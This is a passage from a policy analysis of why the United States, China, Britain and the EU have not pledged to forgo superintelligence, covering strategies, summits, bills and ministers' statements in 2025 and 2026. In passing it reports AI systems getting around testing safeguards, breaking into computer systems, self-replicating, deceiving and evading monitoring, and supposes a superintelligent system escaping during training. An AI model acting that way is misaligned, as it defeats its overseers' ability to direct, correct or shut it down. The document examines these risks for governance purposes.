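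The most striking Chinese text is Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The ruling party's own journal has thus published a plain statement of the concern behind the campaign for a halt.

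It is uncertain how much weight the warning carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. But the warning was probably not a slip, since eleven days later the journal's website ran an extract, Qiushi Online's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), that kept the sentence about human survival intact.

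The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning about survival. Qing Yuan wants "red lines", without specifying where they would lie, and wants AI to stay under human control at all times, a formula that Xi Jinping had used in July. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, to respect each country's right to choose its own rules, and to build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan puts off the hardest problems, including the threat to survival, because rival states do not trust one another enough to solve them.

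Much of the essay is about who benefits from AI. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for splitting the AI supply chain with export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The Chinese government could see a halt agreed under those conditions as a way to make the existing distribution permanent.

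The essay bears on why there is no pledge, because the Chinese state can no longer be described as uniformly dismissive. Between August 2025 and November 2026, official language shifted from hallucinations to human survival, but the policy on capability did not change. If disbelief had been the only obstacle, that policy should have started to change too, although a large government may need more than a few weeks to do so.

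### How a country that is not racing can still decline to pledge

A policy focused on adoption should make it easier for a country to pledge not to build superintelligence. A factory does not need superintelligence to inspect its parts, so China could renounce it and still reach its 90% target. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told Qian's readers in effect that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has argued similarly.

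But if superintelligence is a low priority, so is renouncing it. AI Plus sets ministries and provinces targets for using AI, and officials who must meet them gain nothing by drafting a pledge about machines that do not exist. They may also see a drawback to such a pledge, because the State Council wants better agents, breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and exploration of AI's "uncharted territories", and some of that work could also lead towards superintelligence. Qian describes state-backed laboratories using AI Plus to justify research aimed at AGI, so a serious pledge would require Beijing to separate that research from AI Plus and perhaps stop projects it now funds.

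The goal of self-reliance gives China a more direct reason to object. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati names self-reliance, alongside adoption, as a theme of the plan. China wants to design and make its own advanced chips because foreign governments can withhold theirs. The shared cap on training computation that Scher and colleagues propose might suit China in the short run, since American companies would have to leave more chips idle. But inspections would expose China's chip industry to foreign scrutiny, and limits on computing power might stop the country from closing the gap just as it was gaining confidence that it could.

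In March 2026, Caixin counted seven Chinese models among the world's 28 most capable language models, second only to the American total. A country that expects to catch up loses more from a freeze on AI development than one that expects to stay behind, and will be quicker to suspect the motives of whoever proposes it. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. This suspicion is understandable, since the United States is home to leading AI companies and also imposes the chip controls.

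Open-weight releases also complicate a pledge to forgo superintelligence, because a state that made one would eventually have to stop its companies from releasing models that others could develop further. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, and Phoenix cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that puts China's share of global downloads at 17.1% over the past year, ahead of 15.8% for the United States. Beijing may be moving toward restricting releases for its own reasons. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would protect a national asset but would not by themselves slow development in China.

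None of this requires Chinese leaders to want superintelligence before the United States has it, and scholars disagree about whether they do. *The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, explains Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. It warns that a horse without reins could become a wild one that humans cannot ride. Its answer is better reins, and it treats speed as a requirement of development.

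### The United Kingdom: "an AI maker, not an AI taker"

The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote its 50 recommendations, and ministers accepted nearly all of them. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He recommended faster adoption in business and public services, special zones where developers could build data centres more easily, and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for research by 2030. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would try to secure the country as large a stake as possible in frontier AI.

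The plan's goal is mainly growth, but British ministers used race language as readily as Americans. When he announced the plan, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that the government must act "to win the global race". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, warned that the country risked falling behind the United States and China. Winning was an odd aim for Britain, because its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The plan's recommendations instead aim for a strong position in an industry that others lead.

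Clifford proposed no limit on AI capabilities and left the most serious risks largely to the AI Safety Institute, a government research body that he wanted ministers to keep funding. Britain had set up the institute after hosting the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration, which the United States, China and the EU also signed, already mentioned "unintended issues of control". In January 2025, about two weeks after the Action Plan, the government published the International AI Safety Report, which it had commissioned from a panel led by Yoshua Bengio. The report discusses loss of control at length.

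In February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Its public emphasis moved from bias and freedom of speech to threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and fraud. The institute continued to research loss of control. Its staff tested whether models could copy themselves or evade monitoring, and they funded work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They could not forbid a company to train or release a model, and companies gave them access voluntarily.

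In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It repeatedly delayed the legislation and had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Later plans, such as the July 2025 roadmap for computing capacity, focused on building more infrastructure. When MPs asked for a ban on superintelligence in 2026, the government refused.

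Disbelief in the danger is unlikely to be the only reason Britain has not pledged not to build superintelligence, since few governments have paid as many specialists to study how people might lose control of AI. More likely, ministers see the danger as a subject for research while they actively pursue growth. An institute that can only report its findings does not force them to choose between reducing the danger and pursuing growth.

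### The European Union: loss of control as a risk to manage

In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the AI Continent Action Plan. Its goal was to make Europe a leader in AI through more computing capacity, better access to data, wider adoption, more skilled workers and simpler rules. Announcing the plan, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said, "The global race for AI is far from over." She was addressing Europeans who feared that the United States and China had already won.

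The largest item was a set of AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI, and it justified the gigafactories partly as a way to keep Europe from depending on others for that leap. Zhou puts the fund for the gigafactories at €20 billion and sees the EU as still heavily dependent on American capital and Nvidia chips.

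In 2024 the EU adopted a law, the AI Act, which forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which people receive better or worse treatment because of how a system rates their behaviour. The Act does not forbid any level of capability, but it puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A superintelligent model would very probably qualify, and its developer would then have to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

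A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows developers how they can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies, academics and campaigners. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its possible causes include deception, self-replication and self-improvement. This description of the risk is close to that of Rendall and colleagues, and far more explicit than anything in the American Action Plan.

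Signatories also agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, or seems likely to, they must take further measures before they continue developing or selling it. This is a conditional restraint in form, and may be the nearest thing to a restraint in the strategies and laws of the four governments. Unlike a pledge to forgo superintelligence, however, it lets the developer propose the acceptable level and make the first judgement about whether its own model meets it, so a company that believed it could control a superintelligent system could conclude that the Code allowed it to proceed.

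The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the rules. These powers apply mostly once a model reaches the European market. The AI Act largely excludes research before that point, and it does not cover military or national security uses. If a superintelligent system escaped during training, it would do so before most of these powers applied. The Code partly fills this gap because signatories agree to assess risks throughout development, but signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways.

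The EU's example suggests that policymakers can use race framing and still pay attention to loss of control. Virkkunen spoke of a race in April, and the Code named loss of control as a risk in July. The EU reconciled the two by treating the danger as a property of particular models, which companies can test and correct one at a time. Officials who see the danger this way can take loss of control seriously and still see no need to rule out superintelligence.

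In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the law's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive. The proposal largely kept the duties on developers of the most capable models.

### Why states behind the frontier hold back

The British government and the EU could argue, with some justification, that a pledge not to build superintelligence would make nobody safer, because neither has a company of its own that is close to building it. If an American system escaped human control, Europeans would be in as much danger as everyone else, whatever their governments had pledged.

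A restraint pledge also covers what a state allows on its territory, which weakens this argument. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. The EU can set conditions for any company that wants to sell to its roughly 450 million people, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. A British or European pledge could therefore place a real burden on American developers. That also makes the pledge harder to make, since those developers and their government might retaliate or take their investment elsewhere.

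A country can easily lose AI investment. Zhou reports that in April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in north-east England that might have used up to 31,000 advanced chips. Industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in the United States, and connecting to the grid could take three to eight years. OpenAI said it would return when energy costs and regulation were suitable. Electricity seems to have been the main problem, but a minister who had just seen such a project stall would be reluctant to announce a ban on building superintelligence.

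Adoption figures add to the worry. Zhou says that only 13% of European companies use AI, roughly the figure that the EU's statistics office gave for 2024, although the share has since risen. A finance minister may read this as a sign that Europe is missing out, even though an office using existing AI to draft letters brings superintelligence no closer. A pledge could say so explicitly, but opponents could still present the pledge as another European rule that slows companies down.

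A state that is behind also has a reason to favour restraint, if the leading states accept it too. A reciprocal halt would stop them from pulling further ahead and spare the others the expense of a contest they will probably lose. That bargain looks fairly attractive for Britain and the EU, which have little prospect of taking the lead. China has more to give up, because it has a better chance of catching up. Any of the three would take a risk by moving first, since a unilateral promise would restrict its own companies and leave American ones free to continue.

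## How governments answered calls for restraint in 2025 and 2026

A strategy document can omit superintelligence, but a minister who is asked about it directly has to give some answer, even an evasive one, and a government that refuses to sign a declaration usually gives a reason. These answers and reasons are a useful check on the strategies, although politicians choose these words for an audience too.

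In 2025 and 2026, governments heard calls for restraint from company heads, legislators, campaigners and one another. They mostly answered with promises of human control, testing or transparency, and no major state promised not to build superintelligence.

### Two refusals in Paris

In February 2025 France hosted the third AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed the closing declaration, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

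Vice President Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government, by contrast, agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't address national security enough.

The Paris declaration contained no limit on AI, so the United States and the United Kingdom were not rejecting one when they declined to sign, and China gave nothing up by signing. Still, five months before the White House published the Action Plan, Vance was already treating safety as a distraction from winning in his speech at the summit.

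### After the October 2025 Statement

None of the four governments appears to have replied formally to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but British ministers had to answer related questions in Parliament. In December 2025 Narayan, a junior technology minister, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, and that the government must take the possibility seriously (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When the House of Lords discussed the subject the following month, the government answered that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. It said the AI Security Institute would help ministers spot emerging risks (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

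These ministers were uncertain about superintelligence but did not dismiss it, and uncertainty is a poor reason to refuse a conditional pledge. A government that thinks superintelligence may be impossible gives up little by promising not to allow it before people can control it. The difficulty of defining superintelligence is a better reason, because companies need to know what they may not build, and a vague prohibition might cover useful systems or be easy to evade. But a government with no other objection could have offered to work on a definition, and British ministers talked about monitoring instead.

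### The September calls to slow down and Trump's replies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, because one company acting alone would not be enough. He also called on democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

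Several of his rivals supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of them their chips, thought the fears were overblown.

Amodei asked for less than the October 2025 Statement had, because a company can slow down and still intend to build superintelligence later. Even so, after his essay, governments could no longer refuse restraint on the grounds that the whole industry opposed it.

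Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 14 September, Trump told Huang by telephone during a conference in Los Angeles that the concerns were a hoax and that robots were not going to take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

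In these remarks Trump combined two of the three explanations, that the dangers will not materialise and that the winner of the race gains everything. The first leaves no reason to slow down, whether or not China is competing, and the second might lead a president to press on even if the dangers are real. Either belief would be enough for a refusal, so it is hard to tell which one Trump would have to give up before he changed his mind.

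He also made an argument about growth, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He told reporters that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, a brief version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead improves safety. Like the Action Plan, he did not explain how the country would use its lead.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer ones. He also pointed out that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. That is legally true, but it does not address Amodei's worry about competitors. American officials raise the same worry about China.

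The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, is a clearer example of strategic calculation than Trump. AsiaOne quotes him as wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", so he took the danger at least somewhat seriously. But he also insisted that the United States must not lose its edge over China, because that would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to act to slow development. Neither proposed a specific measure at that point.

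### China's reply to the same call

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo asked all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

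ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes Beijing's "fear-mongering" remarks as a reply to Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. Amodei had also asked for negotiations with China. A Chinese official could accept everything he wrote about the danger and still object to the curbs, so the word "fear-mongering" suggests disbelief in the danger but does not establish it.

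A security dilemma can undermine a proposal for restraint. Americans who favour a slowdown want to protect their country's lead while it lasts, so they combine the slowdown with limits on China. Chinese officials then see the slowdown as another way to keep China behind. The complaint about export controls in the later *Qiushi* essay fits this explanation better than it fits disbelief.

### The UN speech and a new name for AI

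Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, which he has repeatedly called a hoax. He also refused to "stifle growth" in AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

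The comparison with climate change is the best evidence that Trump's disbelief was more than rhetoric. He has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, despite some diplomatic damage, so his scepticism about scientists' warnings has affected policy before. That record is also a reason to doubt that more such warnings would persuade him.

Trump's rejection extended to measures much milder than a ban on superintelligence. Earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) also reports that President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Neither request, as reported, would have required a state to give up any kind of AI. Trump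 did promise that the US Department of Justice would watch AI closely. A national prosecutor can pursue a company that breaks the law but cannot verify what a company in another country is building, and a reciprocal halt would depend on such verification.

In the same speech, Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". A few days earlier, he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. He objected to "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake".

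The name could obstruct campaigners, though there is no sign that he chose it for that purpose. Taken literally, an American promise not to build "super intelligence" would rule out ordinary chatbots. In the United States, a call to ban superintelligence may now sound like a call to ban AI altogether. Negotiators could solve this by specifying the capabilities of the systems they mean, but politicians arguing in public seldom get the chance to define their terms.

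France had arranged a UN Security Council meeting for the day after the speech, on the malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Altman, Amodei and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. Altman and Amodei, who head two leading American AI companies, were therefore due to ask the UN for something close to what Trump had just rejected.

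The American government did not soften its opposition to restraint, at least in September, when several AI companies asked to slow down. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that race framing serves the industry, in which the government opposes restraint mainly because AI companies want it to. But Huang and Sacks, who both had influence with Trump, were still opposed. A chip company loses sales if its customers slow down, so the argument may hold for only part of the industry.

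Roytburg reports that Trump boasted of his administration's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. The context suggests a threat to critics more than a plan to limit AI. But the boast does mean that Trump thought the government had the authority to impose restraint, so he was refusing it for other reasons.

### A voluntary accord and talks with China

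By 2 October Trump had announced a voluntary accord on AI, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the accord as intended to address concerns about the technology. Its voluntary nature fits Sacks's view that companies should decide for themselves how careful to be. The accord is still somewhat surprising, because Trump had called those concerns a hoax less than three weeks earlier. One likely reason for it is the congressional elections that November. AI had become a campaign issue, and voters in both parties were complaining about data centres and electricity bills.

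According to The Star's headline, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his meeting with Xi Jinping in late September. After that meeting, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). One government could use such a channel to tell the other that an AI system had escaped or attacked a network, so that the other would not mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. This would make continued development somewhat safer without slowing it.

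Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

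Bessent described more than the governments wrote down, perhaps because leaders were willing to discuss restraint in private but afraid to look weak in public. A simpler possibility is that the two sides had not really agreed and Bessent exaggerated. In either case, any promise concerned military decisions, so both governments could keep it while companies in their countries built superintelligence for civilian use.

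Trump's tone had changed by then. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

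Between September and November, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting that it needed to be managed, while his concern about China stayed the same. If disbelief had been the main obstacle to restraint, his policy should have changed along with his language, but it changed only as far as a voluntary accord and talks with Beijing. This suggests, but does not prove, that the main obstacle was strategic calculation. He may have softened his language for voters without changing his mind, and ten weeks is a short time for a government to change its policy.

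### "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" and its signatories

The day before Trump's UN speech, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

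According to the President of the Republic of Finland, they asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

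The last phrase comes closer to a reciprocal halt than anything else a large group of governments has signed. It assumes that some levels of capability matter regardless of how people use the AI, and that states would need a way to check on one another. Scher and colleagues build their draft agreement from the same elements. But crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting. The signatories did not propose pausing development while the states met, and they asked other governments only to "explore" the institution.

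The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were missing from the Call's first list of signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. That absence was surprising because France was about to chair a Security Council discussion of the same dangers. The Call remained open to other leaders, and France and Britain may have added their names since. In November, both signed the Paris declaration, whose signatories count the Call among the earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation.

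### The Paris declaration of November 2026

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the declaration at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum on 9 November. About 50 people joined by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Bessent took part but that the United States did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments. The list that Government.nl published the next day has nine, with the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone added.

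| Government | September Call, first list | Paris declaration, first list | Paris declaration, list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| Canada, Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes |

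The declaration lists heads of state and government, which may be why the European Commission does not appear. The EU already imposes duties on developers that go further than the declaration in several respects.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the results that are not sensitive. They also promised to share information about serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. The governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels and recognised a need for clear laws on who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage. The companies also committed to shutdown mechanisms.

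The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", which governments would need before they could trust each other to halt.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. A company can meet all of its terms by testing a superintelligent model, publishing some of the results and installing a way to switch the model off. The signatories do not address what should happen if the tests show that the switch would not work.

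These limits seem to reflect a wish to keep the benefits of AI more than a fear of looking weak. The signatories describe AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. The leaders of nine countries publicly named loss of control as a risk, alongside the firms that might cause it, and none seems to have suffered for it. But they stopped short of any promise that would have required them to give something up.

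### The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

Some legislators were asking for the commitment that governments avoided. On 8 September, Perrigo (2026) noted in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that politicians in both the United States and Britain were seeking bans.

Sanders and Casar combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would cover systems that match human abilities and any that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The second category is closer to what campaigners fear. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and could review models. The agency would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any existing superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.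 Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. This is their answer to people like Johnson who worry about China. But American companies would have to stop as soon as the law took effect, while an agreement with China might take years. Export controls could slow Chinese companies until then, but they would also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that restraint is a way to hold China back. Garekar found no firm plans in Congress for any AI legislation in September, and described a ban on superintelligence as one of several loose proposals.

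In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of artificial superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026), the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists the "effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom among its purposes and would give ministers powers to monitor developers.

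More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to assemble a "coalition of the willing" and pursue an international agreement, so that a British ban would be the first step towards a wider halt.

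The government refused to back the bill but did not reject all new rules. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day Sobel introduced the bill, that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. In a letter of 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which, taken literally, includes a ban. In October, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

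The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November but probably did not happen. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate led by the Welsh MP six days later as the first on the subject in the chamber of the House of Commons. That would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before. MPs do not reach most backbench bills on the Fridays set aside for them, so the lack of a debate would not have been a deliberate rejection. But the government could have given the bill time, and it had already said it would not support the bill.

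Lake asked for limits on the development of "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems, and international leadership through the G20.

### How British ministers handled direct questions

The exchange between Goldsmith and Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates how ministers avoided a commitment. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what talks the government was holding with other countries about regulating the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied for the government on 28 September. He acknowledged "serious risks", described the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts, and said that Britain regulates most AI systems "at the point of use", but did not mention superintelligence.

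Regulation at the point of use suits a system that reads medical scans, because a health regulator can decide whether hospitals may use it. Such regulation would come too late if a superintelligent system escaped during training, as would most of the EU's powers.

Two weeks later, Narayan began a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), with deepfake fraud, fake nude images and cyberattacks. A turn to present-day harms is one of the signs of disbelief, but he also said that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions", and that the government could not rely only on companies to judge the risks. He announced stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

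Narayan's statement does not fit neatly into any of the three explanations. He did not say that a rival would build superintelligence first, and he clearly believed that AI systems could escape their instructions. He focused on resilience, meaning that Britain should be ready when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable policy for a country that does not control the leading American companies, but it would not help much against a superintelligent system, because Britain might not get a chance to respond.

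### Burnham's "line in the sand"

The most explicit warning from any of the four governments came on 30 November. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI companies might be approaching recursive self-improvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called this "a dangerous tipping point" because people might not understand the resulting systems or be able to guarantee control over them.

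Burnham relied partly on a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before and that he made public at once. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange in which he read from it. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It called how far this would go, including whether it would reach recursive self-improvement, "highly uncertain". Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis about what they were seeing in their own research.

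Burnham's proposed response is a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. He wants four guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
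- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help. The latest budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services.

The first guardrail could be the basis of a conditional pledge, since nobody yet knows how to meet it for a superintelligent system. Burnham presented it as a goal, but did not commit Britain to stopping a company that could not meet it. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation.

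His statement is nevertheless strong evidence that disbelief does not explain Britain's position. In January the government had said that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable. By the end of November the prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control, yet he still offered no ban. Burnham did describe the day as the start of a new conversation about AI, so the policy may still change to reflect his warning.

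Strategic calculation explains Burnham's position better, but his calculation differed from the American one. He wanted an international agreement and the growth, jobs and medical advances that he expects from AI, and he did not argue that China would win if Britain stopped. Since a British ban would not have bound American companies outside Britain, he had reason to work for common rules first. The 70 parliamentarians also wanted common rules from the G20, but they asked him to ban superintelligence at home as well.

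The G20 works by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so Burnham needs both governments to agree. The US president had declared his opposition to robust regulation eleven days earlier, and the Chinese government is wary of calls to slow down. Both have already endorsed some form of guardrails or human control, so they could probably accept a general compact, but Burnham would have much more trouble getting them to accept one that required a company to stop. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

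## What governments do: spending, chip exports and selective restraint

A government racing to build superintelligence would probably act much as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. It would run the programme itself, or at least direct the companies doing the work, and spend public money on superintelligence in particular, not on AI in general. It would keep results secret, restrict leading researchers' travel, and stop its rivals from getting the best chips. The United States and China each do only some of this.

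Either country could have a secret programme. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and a small pool of well-known specialists. A government would struggle to take all three from private companies without anyone noticing.

### Private laboratories and public help in the United States

Private companies lead American AI development, and private money pays for most of it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. By comparison, the Pentagon's best-known contracts with frontier developers, which concerned military uses of AI, were worth up to $200 million each. They went to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google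 and xAI the following month.

The federal government mainly helps by making construction easier, as the Action Plan proposed. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the Plan also supports nuclear fission and fusion and better procurement. Officials would want these things whether they expected superintelligence or just wanted construction jobs and cheaper AI services.

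The lack of a state laboratory is only weak evidence against a race, since a president who wanted superintelligence might be content to let companies pursue it with their own money. No federal agency is known to have set the companies a target, pooled their chips or made them share results. This is better evidence, because leaving rival companies to repeat one another's experiments is an inefficient way to beat China to a decisive advantage.

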